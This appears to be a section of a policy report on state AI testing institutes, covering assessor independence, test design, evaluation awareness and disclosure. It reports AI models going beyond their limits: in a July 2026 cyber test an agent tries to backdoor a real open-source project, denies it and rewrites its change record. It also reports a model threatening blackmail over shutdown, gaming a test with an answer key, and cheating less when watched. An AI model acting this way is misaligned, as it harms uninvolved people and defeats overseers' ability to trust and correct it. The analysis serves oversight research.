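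The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models before the agencies make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. The Federation accepts that the extra step would take time and money.

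This would protect the assessment from developers and make favouritism among partners easier to spot. It would do less to limit political control, because the Pentagon would choose the assessors and is the main sponsor of several centres it might choose. In a case involving Anthropic, the company's opponent would choose the assessor. Some members of Congress have considered the Energy Department as a home for the US centre. It has its own laboratories and would be a more independent sponsor, though it also answers to the president. A foreign institute does not answer to the president, but the White House may still be able to delay its access to new models, as Britain's institute found.

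## The objection that the tests are badly designed

A testing institute can mislead people if its tests are poor, even if nobody has captured it. The criticisms below often undermine a finding that a model is safe, but a finding that a model can do something dangerous in a simulation mostly survives them.

### High scores and real laboratories

The best models beat people with doctorates on the UK institute's private biology questions. But someone who wants to make a virus also has to keep cells alive, measure tiny amounts of liquid and notice when something has gone wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help with this kind of laboratory work.

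In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks working in a real laboratory. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the misuse filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups received only safety training. Their work resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Only 4 of the 77 people with a model completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without one. The people with a model did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through most of the intermediate steps. Models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, which are hard for a novice to spot. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

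This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial also used models from mid-2025.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 more recently, in November 2026, but the tests were exercises on paper. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that graders estimated the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

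Written tests are still useful as a first screen. A model that can't produce correct instructions probably can't help a novice much in the laboratory. If a model can produce them, testers have a reason to run a laboratory trial. These trials take too long to guide the decision to release a particular model. OpenAI released GPT-5 while this one was still running. But a trial every year or two would show how well a high written score predicts that a model can help novices in the laboratory.

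Tests can exaggerate danger too. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave models a fictional user's emails, which revealed an affair and a plan to shut the model down, and Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail. The researchers had deliberately closed off the model's other options. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July the UK institute criticised many such experiments for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Aengus Lynch, who led the blackmail study, defended it as a way to show people what the risks look like. That is a fair purpose, as long as readers understand that the result shows what a model can be pushed into, not what it usually does.

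### Dangers that testers miss

In December 2025 the UK government said that "no models in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour". Seven months later, a model in one of the institute's tests tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. The government's statement may have been correct, since it was about older models, but anyone who took it to mean that the danger was remote would have been wrong.

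A test can also understate a model's ability when testers limit how much computing it can use, as with Mythos on The Last Ones. AISI reported in 2026 that raising such limits changes both an agent's measured ability and how fast the frontier seems to advance.

This problem affects failures much more than successes, although testers have to check that a success is genuine. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which web-research test it was taking, found the answer key and used it (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, *The Evaluation Differential*, 2026).

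A negative result is still informative if the testers tried hard. Most criminals have less skill and money than a state institute, so they are unlikely to succeed soon where its staff failed. But they have more time, and they will get better tools later. A negative result should therefore come with the budget the testers used and a date for repeating the test.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The cars ran their pollution controls properly during the test and polluted far more on the road. AI models increasingly recognise tests too, although this seems to be a side effect of greater ability rather than deliberate fraud.

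*EvalDetectBench* (2026) finds that frontier models can distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI says this ability grows with each generation because stronger models are better at detecting fake data and obstacles that look planted. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cites the system card for OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

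Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 for signs that it was treating a situation as a test. In 43% of audit transcripts, such signs appeared to influence a choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The system card contains little information about how those choices changed, which is the main complaint in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

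Other experiments have measured the change in behaviour, with conflicting results. In one, adding a single line to inform Fable 5.2 that its environment measured how agents behave reduced the share of runs in which it cheated from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1. The work took a few days and used one test environment, and peralice (2026) calls it very tentative in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*.

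Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the opposite in a study that OpenAI cites. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The results depended on what a model thought the test was measuring. Models respected the warning 61% of the time when they guessed correctly, but only 23% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because the warning itself looked like a trick. Infobae notes that the match between test and real cases was approximate.

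A third group of researchers found at most small effects in open-weight models, according to the review in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

The Volkswagen comparison is only partly right. Volkswagen's software always made the car look cleaner, whereas a model that recognises a test may look better or worse than it really is. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes against its operators in 5% of test runs, below the acceptable limit of 10%. If recognising the test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model schemes 25% of the time in real use. More test runs would give a more precise estimate of the 5% but would not detect the 20-point difference.

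A model recognizing that it is being tested is less of a problem when the test measures ability. A model that takes over a simulated network has shown that it can, whether or not it knew the network was simulated. The exception is a model that deliberately does badly to hide what it can do.

### When a test harms outsiders

Making a test more realistic, for example by connecting it to the internet, can make it harder to recognise, but it can also be dangerous. The UK institute discovered this in late July 2026, when it was comparing an old cyber range with a new one. It ran seven models on them 122 times in total. The agents had live internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in early August.

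In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 was supposed to break into the simulated network and retrieve some data. It searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found an open-source project whose name happened to match one of the exercise's keywords. Another coincidence then led it to a second developer. Neither developer had anything to do with the test. The agent planned to slip malicious code into one developer's software so that an automatic update could carry it into the simulated network.

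The agent spent 34 hours on this plan, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It submitted the code together with a genuine bug fix and used a second false identity to vouch for it. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and rewrote the record of its changes. It also sent messages and files to the developers under invented names and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. The project's maintainer rejected the code.

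Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them.

The institute noticed the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, three days after it began, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They later found no evidence of real-world harm. But no system monitored the runs in real time, and the attack on the open-source project failed because people outside the institute were careful.

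The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts exaggerate the difference between the models, because a single Mythos agent took most of the 17. A fairer comparison counts the runs with unsanctioned actions, which were 9 of 43 for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even these runs weren't independent, because some agents used what others had left behind.

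Poor test design contributed to the agents' misbehavior. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look as if the agents could only complete the task by going beyond its intended scope, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the main attack in a simulation for the institute. They edited the agent's notes to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, although when asked directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted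 real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 launched the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so 0–13% of the time.

Models' ability to recognise tests complicated this investigation too. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often. They also suspect that Opus 5.5 behaved better partly because it thought it might be in a safety test.

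The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how the institute designs them. The institute then resumed most of its testing. It had also searched about 40,000 transcripts of older tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

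Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that identifying new behaviour like this was "exactly what AISI was set up to do". He has a point, because the institute learned something important and published it within days. But it also created an externality of its own, since the two developers had not agreed to take part and bore a risk so that other people could learn.

Leaving the work to private testers would not have avoided this. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* links one private testing company, Irregular, to incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that in October, after these warnings, agents in a test involving another company, Trajectory Labs, probed the research group's website and impersonated its staff. Anthropic now requires outside testers to cut off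 internet access, monitor continuously and check whether each task is possible. These rules are sensible but make tests less realistic, and so probably easier for models to recognise.

### Harms outside the tests

State institutes concentrate on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Critics object that this leaves out harm to consumers, loss of privacy and the effects of many AI systems acting at once. The objection applies less to Britain's AISI, which has also studied fraud, persuasion, chatbots that flatter their users, and whether chatbots misinform voters. The international network's joint tests have covered leaks of private information. But most of AISI's published tests of named new models are about cyberattacks.

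The economic argument supports focusing on harm to outsiders, since dissatisfied customers can switch to another chatbot. But some harms to consumers are hard for them to foresee. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-question tests can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

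Testing only the most capable models also misses some harm to outsiders. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam. One false tip does little damage, but a model that costs little to run can send thousands of them.

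The most serious omission is how many systems affect the world when they operate together. The agents that shared accounts in July all came from one test, but in ordinary use, agents from rival developers will interact constantly. No developer can easily test how its agents behave alongside competitors' unreleased ones, and none would get the full benefit of the results. An institute with access to several companies' models could run that test, which makes these interactions a better reason for state testing than many of the risks that institutes already cover.

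### Scores that outsiders can't compare

State institutes can score the same model differently for the same reasons private evaluators do. Even one institute's results can vary, as with the 12% and 29% figures for GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outside software.

Thresholds are also unclear. The American test for deciding which models need review is classified, and companies' public thresholds can be vague. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its next biological threshold, but complained that nobody could tell what score would have reached it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, contrasts this with nuclear facilities, which are sorted into hazard categories that each have set safeguards. It proposes a similar public scale for AI within six months.

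The nuclear comparison makes standardizing tests sound easier than it is, because nobody can measure a model's danger as directly as engineers can measure how much radioactive material a building holds. If governments settled on one method now, they might be stuck with a bad one. Institutes could instead run a small set of shared tests under identical conditions, alongside their own. That would show whether a gap between two scores came from the models or the testers.

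### How a pass can make people careless

A poor government test could leave people worse off than no test. A hospital that hears a model has passed may spend less on its own checks. The developer may also become less careful, and could cite the result in court as evidence of reasonable care.

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 models have a dangerous fault. Each faulty model does $100m of damage, or $50m if buyers take precautions. Developers fix every fault the test catches.

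| | Faulty models left | Damage from each | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test, careful buyers | 20 | $50m | $1bn |
| Test catches 60%, careful buyers | 8 | $50m | $0.4bn |
| Test catches 60%, careless buyers | 8 | $100m | $0.8bn |
| Test catches 30%, careless buyers | 14 | $100m | $1.4bn |

In this example, a test that makes buyers careless still reduces the damage if it catches more than half of the faults, but increases it if it catches fewer than half.

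The July incident offers some evidence that this happens, because models' past good behaviour had made the testers themselves less careful. AISI says it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. It also hadn't thought it necessary to tell models with safety training to leave outsiders alone. This is only one case, and it involved experts, who may react differently from staff at a hospital or a bank.

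Bad results can have the opposite effect, as the NCSC's warning after the Zero Energy result showed. The danger therefore comes mainly from results that sound like approval, so the UK institute has a good reason for refusing to certify models as safe.

### Designs that would help

Institutes can publish their protocols without publishing their questions. A useful protocol would give the exact model version, the safeguards in place, the tools, the computing limit, the number of attempts and the scoring rules. Institutes should also keep full records, because testers sometimes discover a fault in a set-up months later. Anthropic found three incidents in 2026 only by reviewing more than 141,000 past test runs. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that customers should be able to find out later whether a fault affected their tests.

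Testing should also continue after release. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and Hsu and Arnesen similarly compared a test with anonymised records of real coding work. A state institute doesn't have such records, but it could give a developer its scoring method to apply to real use, then check a sample of the results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review when a model moves from research to staff use, and another when it moves to release. An institute could repeat its own tests at the same points.

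Aviation offers a model for responding to failures. In the United States, an agency separate from the aviation regulator investigates crashes and publishes the causes, and pilots can report near misses in confidence. People working on AI have begun to copy parts of this system. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that in October 2026 American agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies, including preserving evidence after an incident and sharing near misses with the US centre and the National Security Agency. METR has reviewed OpenAI's incident, and the UK institute is giving METR its transcripts for another review.

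These reviews depend on invitations, whereas aviation investigators have a legal right to the evidence. The UK institute also led the first investigation of its own incident, working closely with the company whose model was involved. It was unusually open about its findings, but few people would want an airline and an aircraft maker to lead the inquiry into their own crash. An independent investigator with legal access would be better. AI investigators do have the advantage of being able to replay an incident from just before it went wrong and change one fact at a time, as Järviniemi and colleagues did.

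Finally, institutes could replace pass marks with statements of what they know and how sure they are. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit that produces limited claims of this kind. An institute might report that a model failed all 300 attempts at a task with its safeguards off, so its success rate under those conditions is probably below 1%. It might add that the model seemed to recognise the test in 40% of the attempts.

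Somebody still has to decide whether to release the model, and a long list of doubts can become an excuse for any decision. Whoever decides should therefore set the acceptable risk before seeing the results. An official who had set a 10% limit for scheming would then know that a measured rate of 5% isn't low enough if the true rate could be 25%.
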